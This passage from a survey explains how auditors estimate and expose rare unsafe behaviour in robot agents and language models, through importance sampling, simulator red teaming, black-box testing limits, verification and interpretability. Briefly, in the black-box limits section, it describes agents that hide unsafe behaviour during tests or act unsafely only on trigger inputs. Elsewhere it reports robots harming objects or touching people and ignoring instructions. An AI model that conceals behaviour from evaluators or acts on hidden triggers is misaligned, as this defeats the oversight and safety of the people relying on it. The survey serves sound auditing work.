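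*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the test and then corrects for this. If scene sᵢ has probability p(sᵢ) in normal use and q(sᵢ) in the test, then

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ fᵢ × p(sᵢ) / q(sᵢ)

where fᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot fails only on wet floors, which make up 1% of its scenes, and does so in 4% of runs there. Its overall failure rate is 0.04%, so 1,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no failure at all. If the auditor makes half the floors wet, 1,000 runs contain about 20 failures. Each counts for 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, and the estimate is 20 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.04%, as it should be.

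The auditor needs to know how common each scene is in normal use, and roughly where the failures are. The *cross-entropy method* can be used to find them in stages. It might first find scenes where the robot comes within 50 cm of a person, then concentrate on similar scenes to find approaches within 20 cm, and finally collisions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) warns that estimates become less stable when there are several separate kinds of failure. The test may then focus on one kind and miss another, making the estimate too low with no sign of a problem. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) shows that many samples can also fall between two regions of failure, where failures are rare. Mixing in some ordinary scenes ensures that no region has zero probability of being sampled.

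Rare behaviour can also come from the agent's own random choices. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a chosen event by changing a model's weights to make the event more likely, then correcting for the change. The paper tests this on events as rare as one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The method needs access to the weights, and it doesn't discover new dangers because someone has to name the event first.

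### Do simulated failures happen on real robots?

Most searches need thousands of runs, so they need a simulator. Srikanth and colleagues compared five instructions for pushing a drinks can, with ten runs of each in simulation and ten on a real robot arm.

| Instruction | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9 |
| Generated 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Generated 2 | 7 | 8 |
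| Generated 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Generated 4 | 10 | 10 |

The simulator picked out the two worst instructions correctly. The largest gap, 4 against 0, could be chance with so few runs.

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) predicted how often a robot would fail in new conditions without running it in them. An image model edited photographs from the robot's cameras, for example to add a person or change the lighting. The method then measured how far the robot model's internal response to each edited image was from its responses to familiar ones, and flagged the image as abnormal if the distance exceeded a cut-off. It set this cut-off so that the share of familiar images flagged matched the robot's usual failure rate. The share of images flagged after an edit was the predicted failure rate for that condition.

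The researchers checked twelve changes in more than 500 real trials with two robot policies. Predicted and real success rates had a rank correlation of 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other, with average errors of 10 and 19 percentage points. With about 20 real trials per change, chance alone would produce an average error of up to about 10 points, so it could explain the first policy's error but not the second's. The method correctly predicted that a new table height would reduce success much more than a person standing nearby. It can't detect changes that the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier object, and it predicts how often the robot fails but not what it does.

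In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 to predict what a robot's four cameras will show after a given sequence of movements. The robot model responds to the generated images as it would to real ones, so the video predicts what the robot would do. Checked against more than 1,600 real trials with eight versions of the robot model, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It also ranked four kinds of scene change by difficulty, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates.

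The team then used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped select scenes whose danger was clear only from the image and the request together. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors lying on the keyboard when told to close the laptop. Both behaviours also occurred when the team rebuilt the scenes with real props.

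These examples show that the simulator can find real hazards. The paper doesn't report how many simulated hazards failed to occur in reality, or how many real ones the simulator missed. The simulator's runs last only eight seconds, it has trouble with contact between small objects, and objects sometimes appear from nowhere. Its low predicted success rates can also hide hazards, because a simulated robot that fails to pick up a knife can't go on to do anything dangerous with it.

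### An audit plan for one agent

Suppose a hospital wants to audit a delivery robot that takes a target return and an optional demonstration prompt. The auditor has a simulator and one day with the real robot, and starts with four factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Target return | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the training returns; the highest; well above the highest |
| Demonstration | None; skilled; clumsy; skilled but for a different delivery |
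| Scene | Usual layout; usual route blocked; person in the corridor; slippery floor; goal moved |
| Decoding | Greedy; temperature 1; temperature 1.5 |

The full grid has 5 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 300 combinations, or 6,000 rollouts at 20 per combination. A covering array needs only 25 combinations. To build it, the auditor numbers each factor's values from 0 and pairs every target i with every scene j. Each pair gets demonstration i + j and decoding setting i + 2j, both modulo 5. If a factor has no value with that number, the auditor can use any of its values. The array includes only 25 of the 100 possible combinations of target, demonstration and scene, so the auditor then runs an adaptive search.

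| Stage | Settings | Runs of each | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering array | 25 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Quality-diversity search | 500 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Repeats of the worst settings | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Real robot, with a padded dummy as the person | 5 | 20 | 100 |

Starting positions vary between runs, so even greedy decoding can produce different behaviour. In 40 runs at the same setting, a behaviour that occurs 5% of the time has an 87% chance of appearing at least once, while one that occurs 1% of the time has a 33% chance.

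For every run, the auditor saves the settings, seed, trajectory and video, and records three things besides the return:

- the route: usual, alternative, or through a forbidden room;
- contact with people: none, a near miss, or a collision;
- the result: delivered, stopped on the way, or delivered to the wrong place.

These give 27 kinds of behaviour, which are also the cells in the quality-diversity search. Two runs with the same return can therefore fall in different cells. Each cell holds the most harmful run found so far, judged for example by speed on impact, along with the number of runs and their settings. Someone also watches a random sample of videos and adds a category for anything the list leaves out, such as pushing a trolley into a doorway. Kanwal and colleagues' measure, the share of positions that the failed runs passed through, is a useful addition, but a robot can reach new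 positions without behaving in a new way.

The third stage needs new seeds because the search overstates how often the unwanted behaviour occurs in the settings it flags. If a collision has a 1% chance in every run, about 20 of the 500 settings in the second stage will show at least one collision in four runs, an apparent rate of 25% or more. A hundred new runs of each suspicious setting will correct most of these false alarms.

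The auditor should choose at least two of the five settings for the real robot from those where the simulator showed no harm. Testing only settings that looked dangerous in simulation can reveal false alarms, but not hazards that the simulator missed.

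## Why can tests by prompting not prove that a behaviour is absent?

Even if none of the 4,100 rollouts in the hospital audit ended in a collision, the auditor couldn't certify that the robot never collides. The robot may be incapable of colliding, or the auditor may not have tried the inputs that would make it collide. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that *black-box* tests, in which an auditor sees only a model's inputs and outputs, can show that a failure exists. But a finite number of such tests, they argue, can't guarantee anything without further assumptions.

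### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has three premises:

1. An auditor can run only finitely many tests.
2. The agent can receive vastly more inputs than that.
3. The training objective doesn't tie the agent's behaviour on untested inputs to its behaviour on tested ones.

An agent that passes every test may therefore still do something harmful on another input.

The numbers behind the second premise are very large. An input of 1,000 tokens, roughly what fits in Gato's context window, can take 1,024¹⁰⁰⁰ or about 10³⁰¹⁰ forms if each token has 1,024 possible values. A billion tests per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷. Most of these inputs are noise that no sensor would produce, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ were realistic, about 10²⁰¹⁰ would remain.

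The third premise is easier to dispute. Two networks that fit the training data equally well can differ not only at targets above the data, as described earlier, but also between tested targets. Suppose an auditor measures how fast a robot drives past a person, at target returns R of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Two agents choose these speeds, in metres per second:

agent A: R/100

agent B: R/100 + 0.5 × sin²(πR/10)

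The added term is zero at every multiple of ten, so both agents produce the same test results.

| Target return | Tested? | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 45 | No | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| 50 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Testing every multiple of five would expose agent B, but replacing the 10 in its formula with a 5 gives an agent that passes those tests too.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce agent B. Networks usually respond similarly to similar inputs, which is why a sweep is useful evidence. But this regularity comes from the network's design and training, and it has exceptions, such as the two-layer network that collapsed in HalfCheetah when its target went beyond the data.

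Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, turns the argument into a theorem. It compares a safe model with one that is unsafe only on certain trigger inputs and identical everywhere else. An auditor runs m random tests and estimates the risk in deployment. For at least one of the two models,

average error ≥ (δ × L / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

Here ε is the share of triggers among the test inputs, δ is their share in deployment, and L is how much worse the unsafe model does on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow and then goes to an owner in a snowy region. If snow makes up one in 10,000 test scenes but half the owner's trips, and L is 1, then after 1,000 tests the average error is at least 11 percentage points, however the results are analysed.

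Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help in the worst case either. If the triggers are scattered as though at random, every test has the same small chance ε of hitting one. Adaptive searches find real failures because those failures often cluster. Srivastava's result therefore rules out a guarantee that covers every possible agent, but searching is still useful.

Casper and colleagues add that, in practice, auditors have to rely on their own ideas of which inputs are relevant, which biases the results. They also note that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's output on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

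### How much a clean record proves

Statistics can still limit how often a behaviour occurs. If an agent fails in a share p of its runs, then n independent runs all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the *zero-failure bound*:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than this, fewer than 5% of such test series would have no failures. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also gives the first two bounds in the table, as examples for robot trials.

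| Runs without a failure | Upper bound, 95% confidence | Failures this allows in a million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 139,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

Some safety standards are far stricter than this. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion working hours, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026). One machine would have to run for about 340,000 years without a failure to support that rate from its operating record alone.

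The bound is also easy to misapply. Suppose the 3,000 rollouts consist of 100 repeats in each of 30 scenes, and the agent either always fails in a scene or never does. The auditor then has only 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. If the auditor's software recognises only half of all failures, the bound doubles. Only randomly sampled runs count towards the bound, not runs that a search program chose.

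### When deployment differs from the test

The zero-failure bound carries over to deployment only if the agent meets the same mix of inputs there. It survives a limited change. If no input is more than k times as common in deployment as it was in the test, then

failure rate in deployment ≤ k × failure rate in the test

With 3,000 clean runs and k = 10, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If an input could never have come up in the test, no value of k is large enough, so the test gives no useful bound for it.

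GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, show that a small change in conditions can make a reliable agent fail. They tested conventional reinforcement-learning agents as black boxes, running 10,000 episodes for each combination of agent and conditions. Without added noise, one agent steered a simulated car to its goals with no task failures, which put an upper bound of 0.04% on its failure rate. When the researchers added random noise scaled to 5% of each sensor's range, the agent failed in 70% of episodes. Noise of the same size in its actions caused no task failures, so testing only that change would have suggested that the agent was robust.

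Even a correctly issued certificate no longer held after such a change. In a similar task with a simpler robot, one agent qualified for certification by failing in 2.9% of episodes, within the limit of 5%. Failures included both unfinished tasks and excessive safety violations. With 10% noise in both its sensors and its actions, the agent failed in 68% of episodes. GS and colleagues therefore limit each certificate to a stated set of operating conditions, and they use a stricter confidence level for each setting because they test many. Someone still has to check that the machine stays within those conditions.

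### Adversaries, feedback and hidden behaviour

An adversary can make k as large as they like. An input that appears once in a billion of a robot's normal inputs may be the only one an attacker uses. Levy and Perl explicitly exclude attacks from their certificates. They also cite research in which minor format changes made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests, at rates of 5–20%.

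An agent's actions affect what it sees next, and this feedback can cause problems even without an attacker. In the maze experiment described earlier, Decision Transformer's own small deviations led it into unfamiliar situations. A test can miss this if it shows the agent separate recorded situations or stops early. Full-length rollouts include the feedback, but only if the people and machines around the agent respond as they will in use.

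Agents that are provably safe alone can also produce unsafe behaviour together, as Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. For example, two delivery robots that each wait for the other to pass could block a corridor that neither would block alone.

An agent may also conceal a behaviour during tests, either because someone designed it to or because of how it was trained. Srivastava proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical black-box test can reliably distinguish some of these agents from safe ones.

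### Assuming that behaviour is smooth

Casper and colleagues' statement allows for additional assumptions, and the most natural one is that a small change in the input changes the behaviour only a little. Suppose the robot's speed can change by at most 0.02 metres per second for each point of target return. If tests cover every multiple of ten, every target up to 100 is within 5 points of a tested one, so the speed there is within 0.1 metres per second of a measured value. Agent B violates the assumption because its speed changes by up to 0.17 metres per second per point.

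This proves that the behaviour is absent for one input and one scene, if the limit of 0.02 is correct. The sweep can't establish that limit, because agents A and B look equally smooth at the tested targets. Provably Lifetime Safe RL, the search for safe targets described earlier, depends on a similar assumption.

Testing a grid of inputs soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. If 25 numbers describe a scene, testing every combination of ten values for each would take 10²⁵ tests. Behaviour also often changes abruptly. A greedy agent switches from one action to another at a threshold, and a difference of one centimetre can determine whether a robot passes a person or hits them.

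Other methods make an assumption about how test scores are distributed. Levy and Perl want a public authority to set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and a developer to show that the system stays below that probability. They use a method called RoMA, which works as follows for a network that classifies images:

1. The program makes many random changes to an image, up to a set size.
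2. It records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and transforms them if they don't.
4. It uses the normal curve to calculate how often a score would exceed the limit.

If the scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a score above 0.7 is five standard deviations above the mean and has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Supporting that figure without assuming a distribution would take about ten million tests with no score above 0.7, whereas RoMA might use a thousand. RoMA can use fewer tests only because it assumes that the normal curve still holds far beyond the observed scores.

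Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores aren't normally distributed in every application. They report that RoMA came within 1% of the exact failure probability on networks of 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation. An error of that size matters little when failures are common, but it could hide a failure rate of one in a thousand. If the scores are normally distributed, the method therefore supports the claim that random changes of a stated size cause failures less often than a stated rate.

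### Formal verification over small regions

Formal verification proves something about every input in a region without running them one by one. Suppose part of a network computes max(0, 2x − 1) from a sensor reading x, and the robot accelerates only if the result is positive. For every x from 0 to 0.4, 2x − 1 is between −1 and −0.2, so the result is 0 and the robot doesn't accelerate.

The calculation requires the network's weights, so it isn't a black-box test. It is also hard to scale, because verifying a network is an NP-complete problem, which means that no known algorithm handles every large case efficiently. Levy and Perl put the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) says that verification can't prove the absence of defects in AI systems, which is true of today's large robot models but too strong for small networks.

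*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) avoids the size limit by splitting the agent in two. A large model reads the camera images and the instruction and condenses them into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network, with two layers of 32 units, takes this list and simple safety readings, such as the distance to the nearest obstacles, and chooses the action. The verifier examines only the small network and checks every possible value of the list, so the proof holds even if the large model misreads the scene.

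Before deployment, the verifier marks the input regions where the small network never chooses a forbidden action. Everywhere else, a *shield* checks each action while the robot runs and replaces it if it is unsafe. The table shows the simulation results.

| Task | Share of inputs certified | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional playground | 99.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
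| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, VLA | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

With the shield, no violations occurred in any of these tests. A real robot also completed 18 runs with the shield without a collision, whereas 27.8% of runs without it had collisions. By the zero-failure bound, 18 collision-free runs alone are still consistent with a collision rate of 15%, so most of the assurance comes from the verification.

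That assurance also has limits. The verifier aims, with 99.99% confidence, to leave at most 0.5% of the certified region unsafe, but a robot could spend much of its time in that part. The safety readings must be accurate, and the rules can refer only to what those readings measure. Corsi and colleagues say, for example, that they can't express the rule that a robot shouldn't put a glass near the edge of a table. They can claim only that, for nearly all readings in the certified region, the robot doesn't choose an action on the forbidden list.

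For some agents, even complete knowledge of the design isn't enough to prove that a behaviour is absent. Franco and Gershenson consider agents that can write and run any computer program. Suppose an agent runs one program and, if it finishes, runs a second, dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe requires knowing whether the first program ever finishes, and no algorithm can determine this for all programs. Strict limits on the agent's context and running time make an answer possible in principle, but the problem is then PSPACE-complete. Computer scientists believe such problems are even harder than NP-complete problems.

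This result concerns a method that would work for every agent, so it doesn't rule out verifying a particular simple agent. The problem might arise for a robot whose supervising language model can write and run its own code, but not for one that chooses among three movements.

### Restricting inputs and actions

An operator can also restrict the inputs instead of trying to test them all. If the hospital's software accepts only target returns of 40, 50 and 60, it doesn't matter what the robot would do at 45. Fixing the decoding settings and blocking demonstration prompts removes more untested combinations. The auditor can then say that behaviour which depends on other settings won't occur, as long as nobody bypasses the software. The camera images and the robot's own history still vary as much as before.

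Restricting the actions can support a stronger claim. If the motor controller can't drive the wheels faster than 0.5 metres per second on a level floor, the robot never drives faster there, whatever the network predicts, so the auditor has to check only the controller. But the robot could still drive slowly into a fire exit and block it.

Franco and Gershenson argue that lists of forbidden or permitted tools can't make an agent perfectly safe if it can run arbitrary programs, partly because infinitely many programs do the same thing as a forbidden one. A limit on motor speed doesn't have this weakness, since the controller can compare two numbers.

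### Forecasting rare behaviour from the worst test results

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. They start from the *elicitation probability* of a query, which is the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can have an elicitation probability of one in a million even if every response the auditor has seen was harmless. The forecast works as follows:

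1. The auditor measures the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. The program converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest.
3. It fits a straight line relating these scores to ln n, where a query in the top 1/n of all queries has at least that score.
4. It extends the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Suppose the top 1% of 1,000 test queries each elicit the behaviour with a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1%, which is the single worst query, with a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although the worst one in the test did so only 0.01% of the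 time.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

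The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source and that nobody adapts their queries to the model. It also assumes that the ten highest scores already show the trend, but an isolated trigger like those in Srivastava's theorem would not affect those scores. The forecast estimates, usually to within about a factor of ten, how likely a named behaviour is on the worst of a given number of similar inputs.

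Applying this to robots would take many rollouts. A language model's predicted probabilities often give the elicitation probability directly, but whether a robot collides depends on a whole rollout. Testing 1,000 scenes with 100 rollouts each would take 100,000 rollouts, and an auditor still couldn't measure probabilities much below 1% in any one scene.

Several methods from 2026 need fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling, drawing samples from a deliberately unsafe model. The method can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 responses, though each estimate applies to a single query.

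*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) instead breaks a rare event into stages. If one in ten cases at each stage reaches the next, an event six stages away has a probability of one in a million, but the auditor only has to estimate probabilities of one in ten. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) concentrate their samples on half-finished responses that look likely to become harmful, but they need the model's internal activations to identify those responses.

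The RareTrap method needs only prompts and responses. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), it produced an estimate in all 40 evaluations of open-weight models, but the estimates depended strongly on the distribution of prompts. An auditor who doesn't know what people will ask of an agent therefore can't settle on one estimate before the agent is released. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities on real queries after deployment, so that an operator can see the highest ones rising and act before the behaviour occurs.

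## What do training data, internal activations and fine-tuning reveal that prompting does not?

An auditor with more than black-box access can check which behaviours the training data contain, look for the parts of the network that produce a behaviour, or train the network a little further and see which behaviours appear. These methods don't prove that a behaviour is absent, but they can suggest new tests and expose abilities that no prompt has brought out.

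### Checking the training data

The simplest check is to count how often each return occurs in the training data, separately for each task and starting state. The counts show which target returns in a sweep the data covers. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph Bloom trained small Decision Transformers on a game in which an agent crosses a grid to a green goal square. The agent earns up to 1 point for arriving and loses 1 point for walking into a wall or a moving obstacle. The average return matched the target at −1, 0 and about 1, but the curve of achieved against requested return was S-shaped instead of straight. Training never included targets between −1 and 0, so the curve in that range is weak evidence of how well the network had learned to match its target.

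Failures that the reward doesn't penalize don't affect returns, so someone has to look for them in the recordings. If an auditor watches 3,000 random episodes and sees no collision, the collision rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. In a dataset with 63 million control episodes, like Gato's, that rate would mean 63,000 episodes with collisions.

An agent can also behave quite differently from its training data. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate 9,875 hours of human play in the video game Bleeding Edge. Players begin a match by running to one of three jumppads, which launch them onto the main island. The agent reached a jumppad in only 56% of 1,000 runs. The recordings feature 13 characters and show what happened before the run, whereas every test used the same character and began with an empty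 history. Jelley and colleagues suspect that this mismatch explains the low success rate.

### What filtering leaves open

Developers often remove poor episodes from the training data, as Gato's developers did. This makes bad behaviour rarer in the data, but it can also remove examples of recovering from mistakes. If the car stays in the middle of the lane in every remaining driving episode, training doesn't determine whether the agent steers back from the edge or drives off the road.

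Bloom's second agent, MemoryDT, learned from deliberately imperfect play. In the task described in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, the agent sees a key or a ball, walks down a corridor and has to turn towards the matching object. A third of its 24,000 training episodes came from a skilled player that sampled actions at temperature 1. The rest came from the same player at temperature 5, where it often left the usual route and sometimes recovered.

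This mixture helps explain how MemoryDT behaves. With a target of 0, it walked to the wrong object. When Bloom also manually moved it off its usual route, its predicted probabilities spread over many actions, including useless ones such as "drop". At a target of 0.9, it gave those actions negligible probability. Bloom attributes the spread to the network imitating the noisier player once it leaves the route. An auditor who knew about the two temperatures could have predicted this and tested for it.

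### Tracing an action back to its records

*Data attribution* measures how much each training episode contributes to a prediction. The most direct method is to delete an episode, retrain the network and compare:

influence of episode i = π(a | h, c) with all the data − π(a | h, c) without episode i

In the delivery robot's log, 90 of the 91 episodes from S with a return of −3 go to room A, and one goes to room B. With a target of −3, a perfectly fitted network gives A a probability of 98.90%. Deleting one of the episodes through A lowers A's probability to 98.89%, while deleting the only episode through B lowers B's probability from 1.1% to zero.

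Attribution can trace a rare behaviour to its source in the training data, but a common behaviour may seem to have no source, because removing any one of the many similar episodes makes little difference. Retraining a large robot model without each episode in turn would take far too much compute, so practical methods estimate how the model's predictions would change. Attribution starts from a prediction to be explained, so it doesn't by itself discover behaviour that nobody has seen.

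### How a small network combines return and observation

Bloom also looked inside his first agent. It had one transformer layer with two attention heads and a feedforward network, and it received only the current observation and the return-to-go. He had simplified the design so that he could split the score for each action into contributions from its parts. He then replaced the output of one part at a time with its average value, a method called *ablation*. The intact agent avoided the goal at a target return of −1 and avoided obstacles at 0.9.

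| Part replaced | Target return | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head 0 | −1 | Enters the goal from above |
| Attention head 1 | 0.9 | Walks into obstacles |
| Feedforward network | −1 | Approaches the goal from the left |

The return token makes the agent more likely to move forward. When an obstacle is ahead, head 1 attends to the observation instead of the return, which makes moving forward less likely. The agent's response thus depends on the target and the observation together. At a target of −1, the agent no longer avoids obstacles.

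The table also shows that avoiding the goal depends on different parts of the network when the agent approaches from different sides. Someone who ablated head 0 and tested only from the left would wrongly conclude that it had no role.

Examining the weights can suggest tests that a sweep would not. The game gives every object a type number and a colour number. For the square directly ahead, Bloom estimated their direct contribution to moving forward, rather than turning right, as

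0.27 × type − 0.742 × colour

This gives −3.17 for a wall (type 2, colour 5) and 1.42 for the goal (type 8, colour 1). The agent therefore avoids walls largely because of their colour. By the same formula, a wall-coloured goal would contribute −1.55, so the agent might turn away from it. Other parts of the network also affect the decision, so an auditor would have to test the agent with such a goal to find out.

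Bloom calls his analysis a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. He had not yet worked out a full mechanism for MemoryDT, which has only three layers.

### Changing features inside robot models

Robot models are too large to examine part by part, so researchers look for individual features that they can recognise and change. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for these features in the feedforward layers, where each neuron adds a fixed vector to the network's running result. They translated these vectors into words from the model's vocabulary, picked neurons whose words related to an idea such as "slow", and held those neurons at a chosen value while the robot ran.

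In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved 28% farther on average with "fast" neurons than with "slow" ones. For tests on a real arm, Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST on recordings that varied in speed or height, without mentioning either in the instructions. The "slow" neurons produced the slowest predicted movements and the "low" neurons the lowest paths. Adding the corresponding word to the instruction had a weaker effect, so an auditor who changed only the instruction would have underestimated the model's range. The "fast" and "high" neurons made little difference.

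A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* addresses this by learning to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few features:

x ≈ b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

Here b is a constant, uᵢ is the direction of feature i, and αᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any moment. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found a feature in π0.5 that was active when the gripper was above an object, just before a grasp. When they added this feature throughout the run, the robot hovered over the object without picking it up. Another feature made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one run the robot hit a basket and pushed it aside.

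An auditor can produce such behaviour without knowing which prompt might cause it, but the experiment doesn't show that any ordinary input would cause it. Swann and colleagues also found that many features with a clear meaning had little or no predictable effect when used for steering.

They also checked which training episodes activated each feature. In one layer of a π0.5 model fine-tuned on LIBERO, they classed 98.4% of the features as memorised, meaning they were active mainly in a few similar episodes. The figure was 94.9% for a model fine-tuned on the more varied DROID dataset. These percentages come from automatic classifiers, each trained on only 30 hand-labelled features.

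Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that Swann and colleagues' result depends on their method of averaging each frame's activations before training the autoencoder. Ahmed and colleagues trained their autoencoder on each token separately, kept a feature's name only if the name also fitted new episodes, and found many general features. The share of memorised features is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a robot model has memorised.

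Steering results differ between OpenVLA and π0.5. For 12 of 14 motion concepts in OpenVLA, holding one named feature at a high value moved the arm in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. In π0.5, amplifying the feature for movement in one direction reduced that movement from 36% of steps to 6%. A feature that reliably predicts a movement can therefore reduce it when amplified.

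Internal features were more useful for detecting failures than for explaining them. In simulated tests with π0.5, a monitor that used the named features detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. For OpenVLA, the written diagnosis gave the correct failure type in only 15 of 48 cases.

### Information that the robot doesn't use

A network can also contain information that hardly affects its actions. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained simple classifiers on robot models' activations to identify the kind of instruction each model had received. The classifiers were over 99% accurate, even though the models often ignored the instruction. When told not to do a task, π0.5 still did it in 29 of 30 runs. Finding that a network represents an instruction not to do a task is therefore no evidence that the robot will obey it.

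Grant and colleagues also recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot was looking at the scene for another. The robot followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. This is not strong evidence of a stored routine, because they replaced the activations in the last two layers of the network that generates actions. Little computation remains after that point, so the result is close to replaying recorded movements.

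Removing a single feature had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information. If an auditor removes a feature and sees no change, the model may still use the information that feature carries.

### Fine-tuning as a test of hidden ability

If a pretrained network learns a behaviour from far fewer examples than an untrained network needs, pretraining must have supplied at least part of that behaviour. The network may already have had the whole behaviour, even though prompts failed to bring it out. Or it may have had only a more basic skill, such as controlling a gripper, and learned the rest from the new examples.

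Gato's block-stacking experiment fits both explanations. All its robot pretraining data showed a red block being stacked on a blue one. Reed and colleagues recorded 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, under three hours of data, and fine-tuned Gato on these plus some simulated examples. It then succeeded in 60% of attempts on the real robot, while a behaviour-cloning model trained from scratch on the new task succeeded in 0.5% (one of 200). That model consistently moved towards the blue block and sometimes placed it on the green one, but almost never made a stable stack. Pretraining seems to have helped most with precise handling.

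The paper doesn't report how well Gato does this task when it is prompted with a demonstration but not fine-tuned, so we can't tell how much it could already do. Fine-tuning seems to have taught it something new, since beforehand Gato stacked red on blue with the same set of three blocks in only 24.5% of attempts. This comparison is rough because the two tasks use different pairs of blocks, and the blocks differ in shape.

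Pretraining doesn't always help. On the Atari game Boxing, which Reed and colleagues had left out of pretraining, a randomly initialised network seemed to do better after fine-tuning than any pretrained one. A fine-tuning test therefore needs a comparison with a network trained from scratch.

It also helps to choose examples that contain nothing new. Jelley and colleagues fine-tuned their game agent on 300 successful runs from its own pretraining data, and its success rate rose from 56% to 89%. CtRL-Sim's developers used the same logic when they fine-tuned their model on collisions it had generated. Since the game agent had already trained on those 300 runs, fine-tuning probably made existing behaviour more frequent. The small number of examples is weak evidence for this, because a network trained from scratch on the same runs also reached a jumppad about 80% of the time. The pretrained agent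 often corrected its course after drifting into situations outside the 300 runs, which is better evidence.

The agent took no instruction or target return, so a user couldn't ask it to go to a particular jumppad. Jelley and colleagues instead trained a reward model on comparisons between runs, then used its scores to train the agent to go consistently to the jumppad they preferred.

Auditors could also limit the new skills a model learns during fine-tuning by changing less of the network. *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) proposes training only the attention heads relevant to a task, though its purpose is efficient learning rather than auditing.

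Fine-tuning can also miss an ability that the network already has. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, compared it with a method that leaves the weights unchanged and filters the activations instead. The program records activations from successful and failed runs, and measures how much they vary in each direction. If s and f, both between 0 and 1, express this variation for successes and failures along the same direction, the filter keeps a share of

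1 / (1/s + 1/(1 − f) − 1)

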